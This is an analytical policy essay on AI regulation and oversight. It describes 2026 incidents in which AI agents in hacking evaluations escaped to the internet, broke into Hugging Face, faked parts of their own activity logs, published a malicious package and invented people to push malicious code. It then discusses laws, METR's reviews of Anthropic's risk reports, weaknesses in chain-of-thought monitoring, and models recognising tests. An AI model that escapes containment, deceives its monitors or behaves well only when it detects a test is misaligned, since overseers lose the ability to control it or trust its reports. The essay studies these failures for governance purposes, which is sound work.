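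OpenAI gave its agents a hacking test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. Agents that got stuck found flaws in a server that supplied software, used it to reach the internet and leave each other messages, and eventually broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. One OpenAI team had seen some of this behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't realise how much it mattered. OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and told the public the next day.

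An outside partner built hacking exercises for Anthropic and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, so Claude could reach real systems without having to break out of anything. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, that its original search had missed.

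AISI gave its agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the agents could do. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It did not anticipate the extent and severity of what the agents did.

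Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these failures differed, but in each case nobody was monitoring the tests. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. A regulator could have required monitoring, a basic precaution, without predicting anything the agents went on to do.

### What the laws in force reached

| Incident | Did an AI law in force cover it? | Did the law require a report? | Could a penalty follow? |
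|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | SB 53 covers risks from internal use; lawyers dispute whether the EU Act does | Unclear in California and in the EU | In California, only for breaking a duty to publish or report, or the company's own framework; in the EU, only if the Act applies |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | As above | Probably not in California; unclear in the EU | As above |
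| AISI's test | Neither law puts duties on a British government tester | Not from AISI, and probably not from the developers | Not for AISI, and probably not for the developers |

California's legislators had foreseen this kind of event. SB 53 requires developers to assess risks that include cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* reports that developers must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law therefore covers internal use, which the EU Act may not.

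The summer's incidents fell outside SB 53 because they did too little harm. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and these break-ins injured nobody. This threshold excludes near misses, the events a regulator could learn most from before serious harm occurs.

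One other category in the statute might apply to OpenAI. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that METR's investigators found OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, but it is unclear whether that is enough. The Institute for Law & AI calls it "far from clear" whether the breach required a report under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (which is not yet in force) or a similar Illinois law, SB 315. Pho (2026) is more definite in an article titled *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the breach would have been covered by SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

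The 15-day deadline also has a gap because it starts only when a developer discovers an incident, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. OpenAI took about eight weeks to say anything if it discovered the problem when one team noticed odd behaviour in late May, but only a day if it discovered it on 20 July. A developer that never looks for incidents has nothing to report, and Anthropic's January incident came to light only in August, while staff were gathering records for METR.

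SB 53 has no penalty for losing control of a model, but California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog, says that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Nolan (2026) reported in February that OpenAI disputed an earlier complaint about a different model (*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

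In Europe, it is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models in internal testing. Gardhouse and colleagues trace part of the problem to the Act's origins in product safety law. Its approach works best for systems that have clear boundaries when they go on sale and a fairly stable level of risk afterwards, and agents have neither. The OpenAI case involved a model that was apparently already on the market, GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as an unreleased prototype. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

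Older laws can apply to AI even though they were made without it in mind. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence under ordinary tort law, whatever method the agents used. Criminal hacking laws fit less well because they generally require that a person meant to break in.

### How a rule can act on a hazard it doesn't name

Defenders of broad regulation reply that legislators don't have to name every hazard. They can require developers to search for risks, require reports when something goes wrong, and set dates for revising the rules. In 2023, for example, Anderljung and colleagues proposed standards that regulators could change quickly and new risk assessments whenever somebody discovered an important capability after release.

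There is a fairly good case that an open-ended duty to look for risks would have prevented the summer's incidents. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in its published reports on earlier models, and METR had warned about agents inside the companies. A regulator could argue that a careful developer would have watched its tests as they ran. The developer's best defence would be that AISI, whose job is to test such models, missed the danger too. A court might hesitate to punish a company for missing something that the government's own specialists had also missed. The duty would then have little force against unforeseen risks, which it exists to cover, at least until the first incident had shown everyone what to look for.

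The evidence for incident reporting is better. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published the results of a search through roughly 141,000 of its test records and encouraged other laboratories to do the same. Meta also disclosed a case. One company's disclosure evidently helped prompt others, and none of the companies was clearly under a legal duty to publish. Public pressure also helped. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University asking for far more detail three days after OpenAI's first statement, and OpenAI published a full technical report in August.

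SB 53 wouldn't spread the lesson in the same way. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't request the incident reports that companies file. The reports go to the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, so a rival laboratory with the same flaw in its test environment might never hear of it. Starting in 2027, the state will publish a report on the incidents companies have reported to it.

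Revising the rules is the slowest part. SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks every year (Brookings), and from 2027 California's technology department must advise lawmakers on redefining the law's scope, according to a legislative analysis (California Legislature). The incidents led to faster proposals. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. On 22 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 a year earlier, asked for it to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen (2026), *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to require monitoring during training and evaluation (Goryachev (2026), *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*).

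Enacting a change takes much longer than proposing one, and the organisations involved acted faster than either legislature. Within weeks, AISI had begun to tighten internet access and build live monitoring, and Anthropic had set conditions that outside partners must meet before running its unreleased models without safeguards. A revised law would therefore mostly bind developers who hadn't had their own incident or hadn't learned from other people's. That is useful if people can survive and correct the first failure of each kind.

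### The record that would settle the question

The disagreement about foresight is largely empirical, and a fairly simple register could make progress on it. For each serious incident, it would need to record:

- whether any law, company framework or published assessment had named that kind of hazard beforehand;
- whether a rule in force applied, and if not, which definition or threshold excluded the case;
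- when the developer first had evidence of the problem, and when the government and the public heard;
- how long any change to the rules took, and whether the same thing happened again afterwards.

The sceptics would be right if most serious incidents were of kinds nobody had named, or if reported failures kept recurring before anyone could amend the rules. Otherwise, their opponents would be right. The few cases available suggest that legislators foresee risks better, and draft laws worse, than the sceptics expect. People had predicted autonomous hacking years before it happened, and SB 53 names it. But the law failed to require a clear report because its harm threshold was too high, which an amendment could fix.

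That conclusion rests on three clusters of incidents plus Meta's, all within a few months and all from cybersecurity tests. The sample is also biased. In its larger search, Anthropic examined about 481 million records, but it looked first for signs of internet access, so the search was much better suited to finding the kind of failure the company already knew about. The same records could contain a hazard that nobody has imagined. The sceptics can fairly say that detected incidents will always make foresight look better than it is.

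California's first public report could reduce the uncertainty a little if it describes what happened in each case. If it gives only totals, nobody outside the government will be able to tell whether legislators failed to think of a hazard or thought of it and set the threshold too high. The report will also leave out any near miss that no company had to report, unless the legislature lowers the threshold first.

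## Whether outsiders can judge the risk an AI company poses

The public learned about the incidents of summer 2026 mostly from the organisations responsible for them, as sceptics of external assessment would expect. The evidence on how much outsiders can find out for themselves so far covers about a year and mostly concerns one non-profit, METR, and one company, Anthropic.

### Reports, reviews and examinations

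People use the word "assessment" for three different things. In a risk report, a developer publishes its own argument about how much danger its models pose, choosing the evidence and drawing the conclusion itself. In an invited review, an outsider judges that argument, or the models themselves, on terms the developer has accepted, and the developer may be paying for the review. In a compelled examination, officials demand documents or access and can punish a refusal.

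Even government testers can depend on developers for access, as Britain's AISI does when it tests models that developers agree to provide. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 overstepped its task in nine of 43 runs in the tests that led to AISI's incident report. AISI could publish what it saw, but it could not order Anthropic to hand over its training records or its next model.

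The EU's AI Office has such powers but has barely begun to use them, so the evidence on external assessment comes almost entirely from invited reviews. These reviews may not amount to audits. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. Financial auditors check companies against accounting standards, but no equivalent standards exist for the risk that an AI escapes human control.

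### How a company argues that its models are safe

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties it might later impose on itself. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not fully negligible.

The report considered nine routes to disaster. In one, a model copies itself out of the company, and in another it poisons the data that will train its successors. Anthropic gave three general reasons to think Opus 4 would not get far along any of them:

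1. It made too many mistakes on long, complex tasks.
2. It could not reliably hide its reasoning while carrying out such tasks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

These reasons support one another, because a model with bad goals does less harm if it is clumsy and easy to catch. But the first reason weakens whenever a developer improves its models, and the second probably does too.

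By August 2026 the argument had grown much longer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its section on misalignment on eight main claims, some of them guarded. For example, if a model had hidden bad aims that showed up across most situations, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, although Claude is itself being assessed.

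*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automated filters) that guard against chemical and biological misuse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists further admissions, including a case where agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

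A company that only wanted to look good would have left much of this out. Still, readers see only the faults that Anthropic found and chose to publish, and the eleven-month gap shows that it can miss a fault for a long time.

### What METR found

METR spent about ten weeks reviewing Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report. It received the unredacted text, a critique by Anthropic's own staff and some of the underlying data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that its judgement would depend on. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what happened with one of these assumptions.

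Developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to write innocent reasoning whatever it is about to do, which makes monitoring less useful. Anthropic first told METR that it had penalised its models' reasoning in this way only to a negligible degree. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

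METR, an outsider with no legal powers, had corrected the record by asking a good question, but it depended on Anthropic to investigate honestly. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers and compare theirs. It managed only one such interview before publishing, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

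Reviewers invited by an AI company can't require it to follow their recommendations. METR, for example, recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning. Ten months later, the August 2026 report disclosed more of this pressure, "quite a lot" in Mowshowitz's words.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning weak in several places. Anthropic's own tests had missed some mild misbehaviour, so METR suspected there was more. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

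The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model, that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

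So METR can recognise a bad argument without assuming its conclusion is false, and it is willing to criticise its host in public. But in both March and May, its confidence came partly from what it observed after release. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would not have had that evidence.

Two reviews of the August 2026 report followed in the autumn. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause more serious harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

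The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, which is longer than the 90-day wait Amodei suggests between models.

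| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 28 October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers, conversations with staff | Checked it before publication under a confidentiality agreement; changed nothing | Very low, with slightly reduced confidence |
| METR, 12 March 2026 | Unredacted report and other material | METR also commented on Anthropic's redactions to its own report | Very low but not negligible; less sure without the weeks of public use |
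| METR, 8 May 2026 | Additional non-public material | Anthropic saw METR's criticisms and prepared a revised report | Very low, but the report didn't establish it |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact; did neither | Low, as a best guess |
| METR, 5 November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Could redact; METR could say when redactions mattered | Low, but an early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |

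METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk all five times. The risk may really have been low, or it may be hard for a reviewer who depends on a company for access to disagree on the most important point. The five verdicts are consistent with both explanations, and so is the absence of a catastrophe, because a risk can be too high for years before anything happens.

Outsiders do better when others can check their findings. METR's *Updates* records that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI with a similar result. A company can test whether a way around its monitor works, so it can't easily dismiss the finding as a difference of opinion. These exercises provide much better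 evidence than the risk ratings do that outsiders can find things a company has missed.

### What the public can check

In 2025 METR thought Anthropic's redactions were small and reasonable. By November 2026 the reviewers were seeing more, but much of it never became public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster.

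That is a respectable reason, particularly for anyone who worries about an AI race. But the redactions prevent other experts from checking METR's reading of the evidence, which was open to dispute. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Two cases suggest that the public versions were more reassuring than the private ones. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the second case, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too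 high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. "Less than two" was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Someone who read only Anthropic's public report would have been too reassured on both points. Neither discrepancy is a scandal, and the public knows about both because an outsider was allowed to compare the versions.

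### Four companies at once

A review of one company can't show whether its rivals are any better. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. It focused on rogue deployments, in which agents run unnoticed. The breaches revealed in July also arose inside companies, so the pilot examined the right area.

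METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. This usefully tells readers where important information is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what that information is.

METR could not make any company take part, and voluntary participation can distort results even when a report discloses its redactions. Suppose ten companies join an assessment and four have a serious problem. Two of the four withdraw after seeing the draft findings, and the terms forbid anyone to mention it. The published report then covers eight companies and finds a problem at two, or 25%, although the rate among the original ten was 40%. A simple remedy is to announce the participants at the start and let the assessor name any that leave.

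Assessors also face a less visible pressure to stay on good terms with the companies. An assessor who wants to come back next year needs the same companies to agree again, and may soften a criticism without being asked to, perhaps without even noticing. More transparency about who left would not help, but a legal right of access would, because the assessor would no longer need an invitation.

### Models that recognise a test

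Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect when it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is, and its test results can mislead an honest company as easily as an outside reviewer.

Suppose a model does something harmful at a rate *r* when it takes a situation to be real. It recognises a fraction *a* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then see harm at a rate of

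*r*(1 − *a*).

A model might behave harmfully in one in 1,000 uses but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see the behaviour in about one trial in 10,000. They will need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with about 3,000 if the model recognised no tests. If it recognises every test, they won't see the behaviour however many trials they run.

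METR argued in 2025 that estimating *a* by counting how often the model writes something like "this looks like a test" in its chain of thought can miss many cases. A model might learn during training to recognise tests without putting the thought into words, and the count would then give only a minimum. METR had a similar doubt about Anthropic's trials of its detection methods, in which auditors found a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The flaw was broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding it was weak evidence that the auditors would catch something subtle.

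This problem makes apparent progress hard to interpret. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about the reason for the improvement. Better training may have improved the newer models, or they may be better at noticing an evaluation.

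In Anthropic's later hacking exercise, the rate of severely harmful choices fell from about 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for newer models. The newer models may have behaved better, or they may have recognised the test more often. Suppose Mythos 5 never recognised the exercise as a test, and the newer models made severely harmful choices just as often as Mythos 5 when they didn't recognise it, but never when they did. They would produce the same 30% if they recognised the test about 63% of the time, since 0.8 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.3. Nothing suggests this happened, but the two percentages alone can't rule it out.

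A test can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model believes nothing is real and so acts more recklessly than it would with real customers. That is little comfort, because a model may hold this belief when the situation is real, as Mythos 5 apparently did in the summer's incidents.

METR proposes measuring this ability directly by training a model to tell tests from real use as well as possible. If even that model can't tell them apart, the original test is probably sound. Testers can also make tests more realistic, but AISI's experience with open internet access shows that doing so has drawbacks.

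### Putting evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers, so the company wants outsiders to see it and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also tied the arrangement to its pledge under the White House Accord to work with external auditors.

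EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). This is a real improvement on the old terms, which gave the company a veto and METR only the report to work from. The review that Jurkovic and colleagues published five days later was still done under those old terms.

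An outside evaluator can be useful before reading anything, because a company that has to hand over complete files tends to find out what is in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the records that led them to the overlooked January incident while assembling files for METR.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Under rules for accountants, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks a similar standard would probably require METR to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any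 authority METR has.

METR's May review and its attacks on the monitoring systems are evidence against the claim that friendship has made METR useless. The objection that evaluators lack authority is much harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the evaluators know that Anthropic can send them home, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

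Anthropic's other arrangement is with the consulting firm Accenture, which it named as an embedded evaluator in September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). By comparison, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

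Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out two conflicts of interest in Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not clearly meet the second condition.

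Accenture's size offers some protection. Its revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so it could afford to lose even a client paying $200 million a year, about 0.3% of that total. The team doing the work might be less willing to lose the contract, since it could be most of the team's business. Accenture also helps other companies deploy AI, and a damning report on Claude would be awkward for those customers. Experiments in other industries found that auditors' reports changed depending on who paid them, which is some reason to take these pressures seriously.

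Anthropic says that the funding should come from a pool or from government, and that it is paying because neither source exists yet. There are also no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they must report it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards of this kind. It calls for secure access to non-public information, safeguards against conflicts of interest, and four levels of assurance that would let readers compare audits. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much on trust. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. METR's early reviews belong near the bottom of this scale. Embedding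 should raise the level of assurance its work provides, but it can hardly reach the highest level while the company decides whether to invite METR and controls some of the redactions.

The paper also recommends that auditors examine the organisation as well as its models, and the summer's events support this. METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, less than four weeks before OpenAI disclosed that model's part in the Hugging Face breach. Testing a model before release reveals little about how carefully its developer runs its own tests, or about a prototype that no outsider has seen.

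### What a law could repair

Many of these weaknesses exist because companies set the terms, and a legislature could change them:

- **The invitation.** A law could give evaluators a right to enter, including at developers that have never invited anyone.
- **Publication.** A regulator could decide which redactions are justified, so that the company no longer would.
- **Payment.** Developers could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign the evaluators.
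- **Timing.** Evaluators could have access during training and internal use, months before they usually get it.
- **Honest answers.** A misleading answer could carry a fine.

When Anthropic gave METR a mistaken answer about training pressure, the only consequence was a revision to the report. The EU's AI Office can already fine a company for a negligent answer of that kind, which should make companies check their records without being asked twice.

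A regulator with legal powers would still have to keep some evidence secret, because publishing it would help rivals or attackers. But it could show the full evidence to several evaluators under confidentiality rules and publish their separate conclusions. This would have been particularly useful in November, when the evidence could be interpreted in several ways and only METR and Anthropic could discuss it. However, involving more evaluators would also give attackers more places to steal secrets from. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

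The other weakness is that researchers have no settled way to measure some of the risks, including whether an increasingly powerful system would try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says even that is generous. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those tests. She worries that people are discussing auditing and verification before there are clear claims to verify.

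The two autumn reviews help to separate lack of access from uncertainty about what the evidence means, though they dealt with different risks. Jurkovic and colleagues had little access and were unsure. METR's other team had extensive access and learned things that the public report obscured, but it was also uncertain what the evidence meant. More access gave reviewers better information, but much of the uncertainty about the risk remained. A legislature that sent inspectors into every laboratory should expect the same result.

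Regulation can't create a missing method for judging risk, but the lack of a method is connected to the lack of access to evidence. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements, and researchers can't improve a method if they never see the evidence it produced. Rules that gave more researchers access to that evidence would probably speed up the science, but they would not guarantee that it arrived in time. Even with a legal right to read AI agents' activity logs, an inspector can't rely on them to learn what the agents did if the agents fake parts of them, as OpenAI's did.

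External assessment is weak at estimating how likely a company's models are to cause a catastrophe, which is the question people most want answered. The claim that it is weak is much less convincing for the many smaller questions that have definite answers, such as whether a filter is running, whether anyone is monitoring the agents, or whether the public version of a report matches the private one. Anthropic's classifier gap lasted eleven months. An inspector with a list of the company's stated safeguards and the right to check each of them every month might well have found the gap in the first month.

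## What audits and self-regulation achieved in other industries

A right to inspect an AI company every month is useful only if the inspector reports truthfully and somebody acts on the report. Factories, chemical companies and aircraft makers have operated under private inspectors and voluntary codes for decades, and researchers have measured how well some of these arrangements worked.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

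The strongest evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the regulator.

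The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

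The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these rechecks but not when they would happen.
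4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' findings in both groups.

| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: rechecks | Reformed system: auditors | Reformed system: rechecks |
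|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just under the limit (75–100% of it), particulates from boilers | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported particulate readings just below the limit for most plants, but few plants' true readings were in that range. Such a reading takes no effort to invent and is unlikely to attract the regulator's attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

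Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the reformed one. The improvement therefore came mainly from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. Air pollution barely changed, and the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

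Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished plants. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, fewer than 10% of the regulator's responses were a closure warning or an order to cut off its power. When a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, over 70% were. Accurate reports therefore gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up, but plants slightly over the limit were unlikely to face such severe penalties.

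The trial can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. Two years may also be too short to see whether the colleges would start colluding with the auditors. Roughly 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit in a given year, and better auditing did nothing to catch them.

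### The chemical industry's code

Unlike Gujarat's regulator, which regularly punished polluters, the American chemical industry tried to improve itself with almost no penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against the whole industry. Its trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, so it could have met the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper.

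King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, using data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's toxic emissions by how dangerous the chemicals were, then compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of the same size and industry. Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their emissions no faster than non-members. In some statistical models members improved more slowly, but that difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between facilities.

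The industry's total emissions, weighted in the same way, fell by nearly half over the period. An executive could truthfully have presented this as progress under Responsible Care. Only the comparison with non-members shows why the fall is poor evidence that the code worked. The programme may have put pressure on non-members by making them look worse. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

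*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three general obstacles to self-regulation programmes. Poor performers may join to look respectable, members may do less than they promised, and companies may benefit from the industry's improved reputation without contributing to it. The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the code, partly because competition law often prevents competitors from punishing one another for breaking a collective agreement. AI companies that want to enforce a joint slowdown face the same difficulty.

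The American nuclear industry had more success. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox point out that a government regulator backed the institute. The institute twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had fewer companies, and they competed less.

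Responsible Care later added mandatory compliance and auditing, according to the trade journalist Nick Basta, so the results up to 1996 are evidence about its weaker early form.

Like that early form, AI companies' safety frameworks let each company choose how much risk to accept. Signing the White House Accord is therefore weak evidence that a company is safer than one that didn't sign, and careless companies may have the most to gain from signing.

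*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when American industrial facilities kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to do so when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with poor records, which most needed to improve, were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

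### Who finds problems in a factory

Clothing and electronics brands often send private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a respected labour standard. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of whom were trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits at almost 6,000 suppliers to find out when auditors report more problems. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid, and 4% fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before. Better-trained teams recorded more, as did teams that included women. Surprise visits made no statistically clear difference.

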